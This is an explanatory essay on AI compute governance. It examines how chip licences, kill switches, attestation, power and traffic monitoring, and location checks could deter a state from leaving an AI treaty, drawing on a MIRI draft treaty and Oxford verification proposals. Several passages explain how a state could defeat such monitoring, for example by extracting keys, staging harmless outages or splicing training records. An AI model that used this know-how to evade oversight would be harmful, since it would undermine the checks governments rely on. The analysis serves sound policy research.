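# Chip licences and data-centre monitoring as barriers to leaving an AI agreement

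## Exit cost and the hardware that might impose it

Advanced AI systems run on specialised computer chips, so governments that wanted to limit AI together could try to do so by controlling those chips. Their agreement might require each member to run its chips under licences that expire, or to install monitoring equipment that the other members can read. Researchers have mostly studied these measures as a way to catch cheating. The measures might also make it slow or expensive for a member to leave and use its chips for forbidden work, which is the subject here. No such agreement exists, so much of the evidence comes from nuclear inspections, exported weapons and chipmaking machines.

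### Why treaties have exits

Governments seldom accept permanent limits on their own security, so arms control treaties normally include a way out. Article X of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member leave on three months' notice if the member itself decides that "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk. The United States used a similar clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted missile defences. It gave six months' notice in December 2001 and withdrew in June 2002. If a treaty has no exit clause, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties presumes that a state may not leave unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. Even then, the state must give twelve months' notice.

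An exit clause also benefits the states that stay, because a government that fears being trapped will hold out for weak terms or refuse to sign. That fear is reasonable with AI, since nobody can say what the technology will look like in five years. But with an exit clause, a state's commitment may last no longer than the notice period. Deleting the clause would not help much, because a determined government can leave in breach of the treaty and face the legal consequences later.

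### What a leaving state keeps

An AI chip is a processor built to do huge numbers of multiplications and additions at once, which make up most of the work of training and running an AI model. AI computing power is usually measured against Nvidia's H100 chip, and one H100-equivalent is the computing power of a single H100. A data centre is a building that houses thousands of chips, with the electricity, cooling and cabling that let them work together on one task.

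A state that leaves an AI agreement still has the data centres on its territory, under its police and courts. A state that quits the Non-Proliferation Treaty likewise keeps its civilian reactors, but it must still produce weapons-grade material and build a bomb. The state leaving the AI agreement has much less left to do, because chips that were used to model proteins can train a forbidden AI system once someone loads different software.

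The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a threshold that the computer scientist Samar Ansari discusses in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). A cluster of 100,000 H100 chips could reach that threshold in roughly 250,000 seconds, or just under three days. Each chip performs about 10^15 operations per second at its peak, and a large training run might achieve 40 per cent of that, so the cluster would deliver around 4 × 10^19 operations per second. A treaty might set a different limit, and a state would also need time to prepare data and code. Still, notice periods of three to twelve months protect the other states only if the leaving state keeps obeying the agreement until the last day.

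In arms control, *breakout time* is the time between a state's decision to abandon limits and its reaching the capability they forbade. *Exit cost* is broader and covers whatever a state loses, or how long it must wait, because it leaves. A *governed chip* is an AI chip that carries a licence mechanism or works under treaty monitoring. Governed chips raise exit cost if they lengthen breakout time. The value of the delay depends on how fast the *remaining parties*, the states still bound by the agreement, can react. For example, two extra weeks would be of little use to governments that need three months to agree on sanctions.

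### Warning, delay and deprivation

Hardware might do three quite different things to a state that leaves, and proposals often blur them.

Monitoring equipment might warn the remaining parties that the limits no longer hold, either because it reports a forbidden use or because its reports stop, but the chips would still run as before.

Delay is a stronger effect. The chips stop or slow down, and the state has to defeat the mechanism or find other chips before it can continue. It loses time but may well regain the use of its hardware.

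Deprivation means that the state never gets useful work out of those chips again, because the mechanism has ruined them or because the state has had to hand them over, as one draft treaty would require. The same device can cause either delay or deprivation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a secure processor attached to an AI chip, inside an enclosure that could destroy the chip if it detects tampering. A clumsy attacker would lose the chip, while a skilled one would be delayed only by the weeks it took to learn how to open the enclosure.

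### Leaving openly and cheating in secret

A *withdrawing state* here means one that announces it is leaving the agreement, unlike a cheat, which stays in and hides its violations. Most research on verification is about cheating. Scher and Thiergart, for example, define verification mechanisms as processes or tools that raise one party's confidence that another is following the rules, typically by detecting violations.

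Hardware must be stronger to hold a state that withdraws than to deter one that cheats. Ansari argues that governance chips need not be tamper-proof as long as tampering leaves evidence, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, relies on detection. This is sensible against a cheat, which fears exposure and would be exposed by a broken seal. But a withdrawing state has already declared itself. It can openly put its best engineers on the problem and wreck a few hundred chips to learn how to unlock the rest. Tamper evidence then gives the remaining parties only a warning, which they already had from the letter of withdrawal.

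The two cases overlap when a state secretly works out how to break the mechanism during its last year of membership and leaves once it has succeeded, as a state could do. Evidence of tampering is valuable here because it pushes that work until after the state announces its exit, when the time it takes counts as delay.

### Keys, reports and permissions

*Firmware* is the low-level software, stored in a device, that starts the device and controls its basic functions. Anyone who can replace a chip's firmware can often change what the chip will run, so designers make the chip accept only firmware with the right digital signature.

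A *digital signature* depends on a pair of matched numbers, a *private key* and a *public key*. The holder of the private key keeps it secret and uses it to compute a signature for a particular message. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature came from the holder of the private key and that nobody has altered the message since, but in practice they can't use the public key to forge a signature. Control over a governed chip therefore depends largely on who has which private key.

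*Remote attestation* is a signed report that proves to a distant party what a chip is and what firmware or software it runs. The chip signs the report with a private key stored inside it. Scher and Thiergart discuss a version that establishes location, using the chip's response times to servers around the world to estimate how far away it is. If someone extracts the key, another device can answer as if it were the chip.

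An *operating licence* is a signed, limited permission sent to a chip from outside. Without a fresh one, the chip slows down or stops. This makes the licence a *deadman's switch*, because it takes effect when permission isn't renewed, without an "off" signal. An export licence, by contrast, permits the sale of a chip but gives no control over it after delivery.

A *kill switch* lets an outside party turn a device off by sending it a command. A state that expects the command can try to block it by cutting the device's connection. But if a chip needs new licences to keep running, disconnecting it only makes it stop sooner, because the licences can't reach it.

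Little of this hardware is ready. Ansari sorted 20 hardware mechanisms into monitoring, verification and enforcement, and rated each on a four-point scale from deployable to speculative. The mechanisms a treaty would need most, including meters built into the chip and enforcement in hardware, were the least mature. For on-chip mechanisms, Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years for development, and that it would take four more years before enough of the new chips were in use. If work began today, that point would come between 2032 and the end of 2034.

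Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful. They think one form of the secure processor could be designed and tested in under two years and then fitted to existing chips. They also stress that physical inspection can often stand in for missing technology, because inspectors can visit a data centre, count the chips and install cameras. Inspection is a fair substitute when the aim is to catch cheats, but it does much less to discourage withdrawal, since a state that leaves can send the inspectors home and keep its chips.

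### Five links in a chain

For hardware to delay or deprive a withdrawing state, five conditions have to hold together.

1. Most of the state's computing power is governed.
2. The mechanism survives a state that holds the chips.
3. Someone other than that state controls the keys.
4. Whoever controls them is willing and legally able to use them.
5. The state cannot soon replace the chips.

The controls would delay a departing state for long only if they covered nearly all of its chips. Suppose again that a state has 100,000 H100-equivalents, and that 90 per cent are governed and stop for good on the day it leaves. The other 10,000 would pass 10^25 operations in 29 days instead of three. With 99 per cent governed, the wait would be about 290 days. Nearly all the delay comes from covering the last few per cent, which are likely to include old chips, smuggled chips and chips in exempt facilities.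 Small sites matter too, because distributed training spreads one job over many locations. Scher and Thiergart point out that it could let sites of perhaps 5,000 chips carry out a large run between them. They would rather track chips from the factory onward than hunt for hidden data centres.

Whether a mechanism would survive in hostile hands is mainly an engineering question, and the answer depends on whether it is meant to delay a party that leaves the agreement or to deprive that party of the use of its chips for good. A mechanism that holds for six months delays the party by six months but does not achieve the second aim. Adapting what chips already contain would be cheapest. The H100 has counters that record how many operations it performs, but Ansari considers them the weakest option against an adversary, because they were built for debugging and firmware can access them.

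If a state's own ministry or chipmaker issues the chip licences, the state can withdraw from the agreement and keep issuing them to itself, with no need to break in to get the keys. A foreign manufacturer, a rival government, an international body or several governments acting jointly could hold the keys instead, but the member would have a different reason to object to each.

Even if an outsider holds the keys, using them may be hard. The same chips may serve hospitals and banks, the withdrawing state may retaliate, and a state that has lawfully left a treaty can argue that nobody has the right to enforce it any longer. If the outsider would not use the keys, they add little to exit cost, however well the hardware is engineered.

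Finally, a lockout can delay a state only for as long as the state needs to buy, rent or make other chips. Renting is the quickest option and requires no chips at home. The US has started to treat renting as a loophole in its export controls. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

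A country that makes its own AI chips can weaken several links at once, because it may start with many ungoverned chips, may hold the keys to the governed ones, and can manufacture substitutes. Warning of an exit would still be possible after most of these failures, since it requires governed chips and honest reports only until the exit and doesn't depend on anyone being willing to switch anything off.

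### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

The United States and China are talking about AI at the highest level, so far in general terms. After a three-day summit in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). The White House calls the November talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

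Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China's official account mentioned preventing security risks and keeping AI "always under human control". Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, was unimpressed and expected more from each side's self-interest, and from researchers and companies sharing information without a treaty, than from a top-down accord. The most specific commitment came from the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who said the leaders wanted a human involved in any major military operation. That commitment concerns how armed forces act, and a government could keep or break it without doing anything to its chips. The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December, at the summit of the G20 group of large economies in Miami.

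Britain has a more detailed plan. The Prime Minister's Office announced on November 30 that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety (*Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, 2026). The compact would rest on four guardrails: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts can check how developers manage those risks; and AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors. Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish proposed international standards before the Miami meeting. According to the Greek news site Enikos, summarising a Politico analysis, Britain's first task will be to secure agreement on technical standards, and it will have to overcome American reservations to do so (*«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, 2026).

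Neither the US–China talks nor the British plan has adopted chip licences or monitoring hardware, and the American position would make them hard to add. A White House official said that Washington would press G20 members not to create new AI oversight bodies (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*). Independent checks on developers could perhaps go ahead through existing national institutes. But chip licences that bind governments need a keyholder that rival states will accept, and the obvious candidate is a new international body.

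## A draft treaty that requires a leaving state to give up its chips

The most detailed exit terms so far come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty with a commentary on each article. They concede that the political will for it doesn't yet exist.

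In the draft, the US and China lead a coalition of states and are at first the only members of its Executive Council. Coalition members may not train an AI system with more than 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and they need inspectors' approval to train one with more than 10^22. Any set of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s counts as a *covered chip cluster*, and its owner must keep it in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule also applies to organisations much smaller than the large AI companies. A staff of experts, the Coalition Technical Body, coordinates the inspections.

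### The withdrawal clause

Article XV begins conventionally. The agreement has no end date, and a party may leave on the same "extraordinary events" ground as in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. According to Nielsen and Simpson (2004), that treaty's negotiators based its exit clause on the one in the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. A party leaving under Article XV must give 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The convention requires a leaving state to explain which events it has in mind (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site), but Article XV is more lenient and does not.

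Unusually, during those 12 months the state must help the Technical Body and the council members certify that it will be unable to train or run dangerous AI after it leaves. In particular, it must either send its covered clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment to a place abroad under council-approved control or permanently disable them under supervision.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement goes beyond the precedents they could readily find. Other treaties restrict leaving by law alone, including several that Finke (2026) surveyed in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. The Paris climate agreement, for example, allowed no withdrawal in its first three years, and a state at war cannot leave the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons until the war ends. Neither treaty requires a leaving state to give up anything it owns.

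A leaving state that complied with Article XV would lose its chips permanently. Scher and colleagues think that if the world had decommissioned its AI chips and the industry that makes them, a country might need a decade or more to build the necessary infrastructure. They decided against worldwide decommissioning because AI chips have so many safe uses, but they would impose something close to it on a state that leaves.

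Inspectors would know what to collect because Article V requires members to update a register of their covered clusters every 90 days, with locations, quantities and, where available, serial numbers. A broken chip counts as a working one until the Technical Body has certified its destruction.

The duty to hand over clusters doesn't cover small sets of chips, though. Members may keep sets of 16 or fewer outside monitored sites. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take two years to reach 10^24 operations. A state that had left could connect a hundred such sets and get there in about a week. To prevent this, inspectors would have to rely on the broader duty to certify that the state can't train dangerous systems, and look for chips that it never had to register.

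The state would also keep its researchers. The draft restricts research on more efficient training because, on past trends, the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. After leaving, the state could resume that research and make better use of any chips it still had.

### The articles behind it

Article VI allows the council to cap annual production of AI chips, so that no member builds up a stock that would shorten its route to superintelligence after withdrawal. Members can normally expect approval to buy chips from one another, but a sale of chipmaking equipment needs the consent of every council member, after an assessment of the risk that the buyer will divert it or leave the agreement. The rule for equipment is stricter because, according to Scher and colleagues, a chip is useful for only a few years, whereas a country that joined, built up a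 chip industry and then left could go on making chips for many years. The sales rule does not apply to factories that a member already has.

Article VII covers how inspectors check what chips are doing. The permitted methods include cameras, power measurements, visits and "remote deactivation capabilities", which would let the council disable chips if it cannot verify compliance. The last is in effect a kill switch, but the treaty doesn't require it. The Technical Body chooses which methods to use, and either council member can veto its choice.

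*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version that accompanied the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, included neither remote deactivation nor the production cap. Its 15-member council took most decisions by majority. The later council acts only by consensus, which gives the US and China, the two leading AI powers, a veto over the use of remote deactivation.

Article XII allows any party to take *protective actions* against any state, member or not, on credible evidence that the state is developing superintelligence in breach of the rules or is about to. These can include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. Sanctions and other peaceful measures should come first, except in emergencies. A party does not need the council's permission, but the council reviews the action afterwards. Article XV makes explicit that a state remains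 exposed to such actions after it leaves.

### If the state keeps its chips

MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement describes Article XV as a process for "orderly withdrawal". Withdrawal might be orderly if the leaving state cooperates, but a member could also give notice, wait a few months and then refuse to hand anything over.

A leaving state that refuses to give up its chips is still a party to the treaty, so it is in breach, and the other parties can complain under Article XI. The state has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to answer it. The council can then require more monitoring, order the state to give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend protective actions. An order to give up hardware adds little if the state has already refused. If the state also sends the inspectors home, Article VII requires it to power down the chips they can no longer check, but its own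 staff control the power and could leave the chips running.

Meanwhile, a cluster of 100,000 H100s could pass the treaty's limit of 10^24 operations in about seven hours, on the same assumptions as the three-day estimate for the EU's threshold. The state would not have superintelligence by then, because the limit is deliberately low. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about three times as much computation to train its V3 model. But a procedure that allows five days for a reply can't stop a well-prepared state from passing the limit.

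The remaining parties' options depend on quite different things:

| Measure | What it depends on | If the US or China is leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Remove or destroy chips under supervision (Article XV) | The leaving state's cooperation | No different |
| Order the state to accept monitoring or give up hardware (Article XI) | Council consensus, then the state's cooperation | It can veto the order |
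| Disable chips remotely (Article VII) | Working hardware and council consensus | It can veto the command |
| Refuse to sell it chips and equipment (Article VI) | Cooperation among the suppliers | Slow to take effect, and weaker if it makes its own chips |
| Sabotage, seize or bomb facilities (Article XII) | Force | Any party may act alone, against a nuclear power |

The draft would therefore bind a small state more tightly than the treaty's founders, the US and China. If those two agreed, they could switch off a third country's clusters, provided the clusters had the shut-off hardware. Neither could do this to the other during the notice year, because Article III requires consensus and lets a departing member keep its veto. The veto would presumably lapse when that member left, but by then its engineers would have had a year to try to disable the shut-off mechanism.

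Even the case for force is unclear at first. A state that keeps its chips and runs only existing models has broken Article XV, but it has not obviously begun to develop superintelligence. The draft's definitions treat unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. The remaining parties would therefore have firm grounds for force once such training had started, but by then it may be too late to stop it. Before then, they would have to show that the state was about to start.

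In a post about countries outside the agreement, MIRI described member states that want to leave as an outsized risk, because members would hold most of the world's AI hardware. MIRI also warned that governments with their own chips may abandon the agreement and join the race if they doubt they can stop another state from rushing to build superintelligence.

### Three stronger options

Scher and colleagues note in their commentary that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme after the country left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They then list three ways to make withdrawal harder but include none of them in the draft.

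One is a pair of mutual kill switches, which the US and China would install inside covered clusters. Either country could permanently shut off the other's clusters without its consent, whereas the remote deactivation in Article VII requires the target's consent. Each government would therefore have to worry that the other might use the switch in a quarrel unrelated to AI.

Another option is to put every new AI chip under an operating licence that several parties must approve. If a country withdrew, the others could let its licences lapse. Chips already in use would be unaffected unless someone could retrofit them, so the effect would grow only as new chips replaced old ones.

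The remaining option is to put key AI infrastructure in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if its owner withdrew from the agreement. The owner would use its chips over a network, as cloud customers already do. This needs no new chip technology, and the owner's engineers could not take the chips apart to defeat a lock, because the host country's police would guard the data centres.

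The arrangement would then depend on the host being willing to seize a great power's property and able to withstand the pressure that follows. The host might also leave the agreement while holding other countries' chips, or threaten to cut off access to them during a trade dispute. Armed forces and intelligence agencies would be especially reluctant to run secret work abroad. The draft already allows less intrusive inspection at sensitive sites, but a similar exemption for chips used in secret work would let a state keep some at home, perhaps enough to remove most of the delay.

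Scher and colleagues explain the omission of all three only briefly, saying that the draft "sticks to minimal deterrence methods". Other passages suggest fuller reasons. They were trying to balance effectiveness against what governments might accept, and they are optimistic that strong verification and a will to enforce the rules would be enough. Governments have been slow to accept tougher exit terms elsewhere. Ford writes in the *Fletcher Forum* that there have been plenty of ideas for deterring withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but they have not been acted on.

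Another obstacle is that current chips probably have security flaws that would let their owners bypass remote monitoring, according to Scher and colleagues. They cite an estimate that good on-chip controls would take two to five years to develop. That estimate covers only controls against a state that fears getting caught, so controls that work against a state that leaves openly would presumably take longer.

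One of the drafters admits to having little confidence in the withdrawal terms, because they lack the relevant expertise, and expects governments to negotiate over them at length. The drafter also doubts that many states would want to leave, since members could keep using AI chips while outsiders would get none or risk having their projects disrupted. That argument is reasonable so long as leaders still fear superintelligence. But the governments most likely to withdraw are those that have stopped believing in the danger or that fear a rival more, and they will see the choice differently.

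### Other proposals

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the enforcement measures in eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four include kill switches: the MIRI draft, the proposals by Aguirre and by Miotti and colleagues, and Scher and Thiergart's catalogue of verification mechanisms. Three include offline licensing, in which a chip needs a licence to operate but not a network connection: the proposals by Al Ramiah and colleagues and by Harack and colleagues, and Scher and Thiergart's catalogue. The proposals by Baker and colleagues and by Wasil and colleagues include neither measure. Apart from the MIRI draft, only Al Ramiah and colleagues propose production caps or export controls on chipmaking equipment.

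The comparison has no category for withdrawal terms, so it doesn't show which of the other proposals deal with exit. The nearest category is "escape from the control regime", meaning that a monitored facility breaks the rules. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a complete shutdown remains reliable as a last resort in that case, because the operator can cut the power to all of a facility's chips from a single point. That would work against a company whose government wants to stop it, but not against a government that is leaving the agreement and has no wish to cut the power.

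Finke assumes, more pessimistically, that the parties cannot halt one another's chips and comply mainly to protect their reputations. His proposed agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would work out when it is safe to relax the limits. A state could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, a third of MIRI's notice period.

Finke has in mind a country outside the agreement that obtains enough chips to catch up and starts building a data centre for them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre to date took about four months, so a member that gave notice when construction began would be free to respond by the time it finished. If no outsider could realistically catch up, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

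Under the MIRI draft, a state in that position would have to surrender its chips to be free to compete with a rival that was acquiring them. It would do better to break the agreement without giving notice, since it would keep its chips and face much the same sanctions and protective actions as a former party that refused to hand them over. Finke warns more generally that states are more likely to violate an agreement that leaves them too little sovereignty. Under the MIRI draft, the members would act together to deny the rival chips and, as a last resort, use force against its data centres. A government that trusted the others to do this would have little reason to leave.

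## Verification equipment in data centres

The MIRI draft leaves inspectors to choose how to check what chips are doing. In 2025 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at Oxford University, set out a detailed scheme in *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues. The scheme is meant to let a government prove that its data centres follow agreed rules without revealing its models, data or code.

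The scheme would place simple devices, built only for verification, inside each member's data centres to record what the chips do. The records would go to a separate data centre in a neutral country for checking. Both sides would inspect and guard that data centre together.

A *cryptographic commitment*, a short string computed from a file, links the two. Anyone who later sees the file can recompute the string and check that it matches. In practice, nobody can work out the file from the string or find another file that gives the same string. The other parties would receive the strings during the work. When a check was due, the monitored state would send the encrypted files to the neutral data centre. Computers there would confirm that the files matched the strings, run the agreed tests, release only the verdict and delete the files.

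Harack and colleagues made pessimistic assumptions, including that states could spread training over many small sites and that a treaty might cover secret military work. They still concluded that rules on data-centre computing, which nobody could verify in 2025, might become verifiable after five years of serious effort.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of verification, each meant to catch a large violation by itself. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that tap network traffic, and sensors that measure quantities such as power. The others are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. A state that leaves the agreement can disconnect the equipment and stop its staff from meeting inspectors, but foreign intelligence agencies can continue their work because they don't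 depend on its cooperation.

### What a chip can report about itself

Remote attestation, the signed report on a chip's firmware or software, starts in the factory. On Nvidia's H100, according to Ansari, the manufacturer fuses a private key into the chip. Whenever the chip starts, a process called *secure boot* rejects any firmware without a valid signature, and the chip computes a fingerprint of what it has loaded.

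A remote inspector then sends the chip a new random number. The chip puts the number and the fingerprint into a message and signs it with its private key. The inspector checks the signature with the chip's public key and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved firmware. Without the random number, someone could record a valid reply and replay it later.

This identifies the firmware but not the model that the chip is training. Baker and colleagues therefore propose that the firmware issue a signed certificate for every job, recording its code, input data and result. The owner might delete an incriminating certificate, so the chip would also count the certificates it issued. Normally the chip's maker decides which firmware is acceptable. China would have little reason to trust an American company with that decision, so a treaty might have to give it to someone else.

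Nvidia designed the H100's protections for clouds that many customers share, and those protections don't cover physical attacks on the chip itself. Researchers with physical access to the hardware have defeated commercial attestation systems. A government has that access to its own chips every day, so the scheme also needs cameras, inspections and casings that show signs of tampering.

When a state leaves the agreement, its technicians can cut the link to the inspectors or ignore their queries. The inspectors find out at the next scheduled query, which might be a minute or a day away, and the chips keep working in the meantime. Secure boot may keep the treaty's firmware in place, but firmware that only writes certificates does not stop anyone from training a forbidden model.

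### Measuring traffic and power

Harack and colleagues prefer to put new verification features outside the AI chip. Nobody can check the whole structure of a finished leading-edge chip without destroying it, and chipmakers guard their designs closely. A separate device can use older and simpler chips, which rival governments could inspect or even manufacture together. Harack and colleagues think that, with a focused effort, it might take as little as several months to design, build and deploy such devices.

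One kind of device would sit where data enters and leaves a group of chips, compute cryptographic commitments to the traffic and send them to the other parties. Moving it closer to the individual chips would reveal more, but there would soon be too much data to record in full. According to Baker and colleagues, links between servers carry around 100 gigabytes a second, and links between chips can carry a terabyte or more. A recorder would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds or less, so it could keep only samples. No one has worked out how to show from recorded traffic that a cluster ran the declared job and nothing else.

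Power meters are simpler. They show when chips are busy, and inspectors can compare the busy hours with the hours that the declared work should have taken:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × efficiency)

Suppose a state runs 10,000 H100s for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours. Each chip can perform about 3.6 × 10^18 operations an hour at its peak, and inspectors assume that the state achieves 40 per cent of that. If it declares 10^25 operations, that accounts for nearly every hour. But if its engineers have secretly reached 50 per cent, the declared work took only about four-fifths of the time. In the remaining hours, the chips could have performed more than 2.5 × 10^24 further operations, over twice the limit in the MIRI draft. Inspectors can guard against this by assuming a high efficiency, but an honest operator that uses its chips less efficiently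 would then have hours it couldn't explain.

Finer measurements would reduce the error, but someone who samples a chip's power use a thousand times a second can sometimes extract the data the chip is processing. Governments will therefore want to release only totals or averages.

A state that leaves the agreement can unplug all of this equipment. Removing a recorder that only copies traffic doesn't disturb the network. If traffic passes through the device, technicians have to replace the device with an ordinary switch, which might take days for a state that had stocked switches in advance.

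The other parties would notice almost at once because a steady stream of data would stop, but the chips would keep running. For small data centres housed in shipping containers, Harack and colleagues suggest that a set number of seconds without data could automatically trigger a new inspection. However, a broken cable can also stop the data, and a government preparing to leave could stage a few harmless failures first so that the deliberate cutoff looks routine.

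In one variant, gateways at the edge of a data centre could encrypt all outgoing data with keys from both sides, so that neither side could read it alone. A state that left the agreement might then lose access to backups stored elsewhere, but it would keep whatever was inside the building, including the chips.

### Repeating samples of the work

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. Inspectors could choose two neighbouring checkpoints at random and repeat the training between them on chips they trust, using the code and data that the state says it used. If the result is close to the second checkpoint, the state probably did what it declared. Inspectors can't always expect an exact match, because the same computation may give slightly different results on different hardware.

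Random checks are good at catching large frauds. If a state has faked 5 per cent of the stretches, 50 checks have about a 92 per cent chance of hitting at least one. But they would rarely catch a record made by joining pieces of two genuine training runs, because only the join is false. With one join among 10,000 stretches, 50 checks would find it once in 200 attempts. Baker and colleagues would add tests that take little compute and cover every stretch, such as looking for abrupt jumps in the model's parameters. They would also require the state to start training from verifiably random values and use its data in a random order, which makes a false history much harder to construct. They accept that someone may still invent a trick these tests miss.

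The repeat runs need the state's most valuable secrets, so they would take place in the neutral data centre. Nothing would go in or out unless both sides agreed, and each might keep the right to wipe or destroy the machines' memory if the other tried to seize it. Harack and colleagues think construction could begin immediately, but when they wrote, they knew of no public solution to the security problems and no civilian AI data centre that experts believed could withstand a serious attack by a state with strong cyber forces.

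A state that leaves stops sending files to the neutral data centre. Its own chips keep working, because the neutral data centre has no control over them. The other states learn that it has stopped when a delivery fails to arrive, which may be much later than they would notice a cut cable. Governments with secrets to protect will want a long gap between the work and the check. But 100,000 H100s can reach 10^25 operations in about three days, so monthly checks would let a state finish a forbidden run and announce its withdrawal before the next check.

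### Finding a chip by its delay

Attestation can also show roughly where a chip is. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. A server sends the chip a random number and times the signed reply. If the round trip takes *t* milliseconds, then:

maximum distance = 300 km × *t* ÷ 2

Suppose a chip is meant to be in Singapore, and a server there sends it a message and gets a reply 10 milliseconds later. The chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server, because no signal travels faster than light. It can't be in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away, because the round trip would take at least 30 milliseconds. Light travels about a third more slowly in optical fibre, so the chip is probably within 1,000 kilometres, but a cautious inspector would allow for a faster link.

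The method gives only a maximum distance, because a chip's owner can delay the reply but can't make it arrive early. The 1,500-kilometre circle also includes Bangkok and Jakarta. Servers in other cities would narrow the area. Every millisecond the chip spends computing its signature adds 150 kilometres to the circle's radius.

Ansari cites an estimate by the researchers Brass and Aarne that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University has since studied the idea as a way to enforce US export controls. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, found that timing checks backed by physical inspections were the most robust and feasible way to locate chips. It described the cost as "feasible but non-trivial" and warned that the method's significant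 shortcomings had received too little attention.

A state that leaves openly can block the servers' queries. The other parties will know by the next round of checks, but the chips will still work. Location checks are more useful in the months before an exit, when a state might be moving chips to undeclared sites, although a chip moved a short distance could still be inside the same circle.

The other parties also keep their records of where the chips were, which would matter if they were considering military strikes. Harack and colleagues describe a possible bargain in which states could develop new AI systems only in large data centres at known locations, but could run finished military systems in containers at secret locations. A state that began to leave would put its development centres at risk but would probably keep much of the AI that its armed forces relied on, so a rival would gain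 less from striking first.

### Readiness and cost

Ansari's ratings show that some of the equipment is closer to ready than the rest. A mechanism rated "near-term" needs engineering but no fundamental research, while one rated "requires R&D" is plausible but has no working prototype.

| Mechanism | Rating | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Deployable now | Inspectors can't watch continuously |
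| Power monitoring | Deployable now for rough detection; near-term for identifying AI work | Nobody has published its false-alarm rate |
| Location from signal delay | Near-term in software; requires R&D for strongly tamper-resistant hardware | Large-scale spoofing |
| Attestation | Near-term on commercial chips; requires R&D to resist a state | Physical attack |
| Private proof of what a chip ran | Requires R&D | Jobs that span many chips |
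| Re-running training | Requires R&D | Faked training records |
| Tamper-proof processor beside the chip | Requires R&D | Strong physical security could take several years |

Software that classifies computing jobs from power, network and chip readings has recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model in cooperative data centres. Its accuracy would probably be lower under a treaty, where operators might disguise their work. Researchers have not systematically tested the software against such operators.

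Early pilots have also relied on goodwill. Britain's AI Security Institute worked with the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, to run confidential safety tests on protected hardware. According to Baker and colleagues, developers have also released a limited version of the job certificates as open-source software. These projects suggest that the basic functions work when the parties want them to, but a government trying to break the equipment would be a much harder test.

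The largest possible cost is replacing chips whose built-in security turns out to be flawed, since engineers can't usually repair such flaws after manufacture. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Devices outside the chip would avoid that expense, but the most precise monitoring might need one per chip, or millions in total. One per server rack would be cheaper but less accurate. Research funding has been tiny by comparison, with $4.1 million in 2024 for tamper-proof processors and similar devices, and an expected $2–10 million announced in 2025 for chip-based mechanisms more broadly.

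### Why the chips keep running

All this equipment observes the chips, which can compute without it. An agreement that relies on it is *verification-based*, meaning the hardware reports what chips do but does not restrict them. A government can therefore end the monitoring without losing computing power, much as it can switch off a nuclear inspector's camera and keep the reactor. Harack and colleagues point out that foreign guards could protect equipment inside a country, as they protect an embassy, but the host could still take it by force.

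Monitoring equipment would give the other parties more than a warning that a state has left. They would also know, as of the last report, how many chips the state had, what it had been training and how much capacity it was keeping idle. From this they could estimate its breakout time and judge whether they had days or months to respond. Without those records, they might have to assume the worst.

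The equipment could deprive a leaving state of its chips if they were abroad. Harack and colleagues suggest that governments could gradually move more of their own AI computing into neutral data centres, in step with one another. A state that left would lose whatever it had placed there, but it could still freely use the chips it had at home. The proposal resembles the third-country option that MIRI considered, except that governments could start with a small share of their computing and raise it as trust grew.

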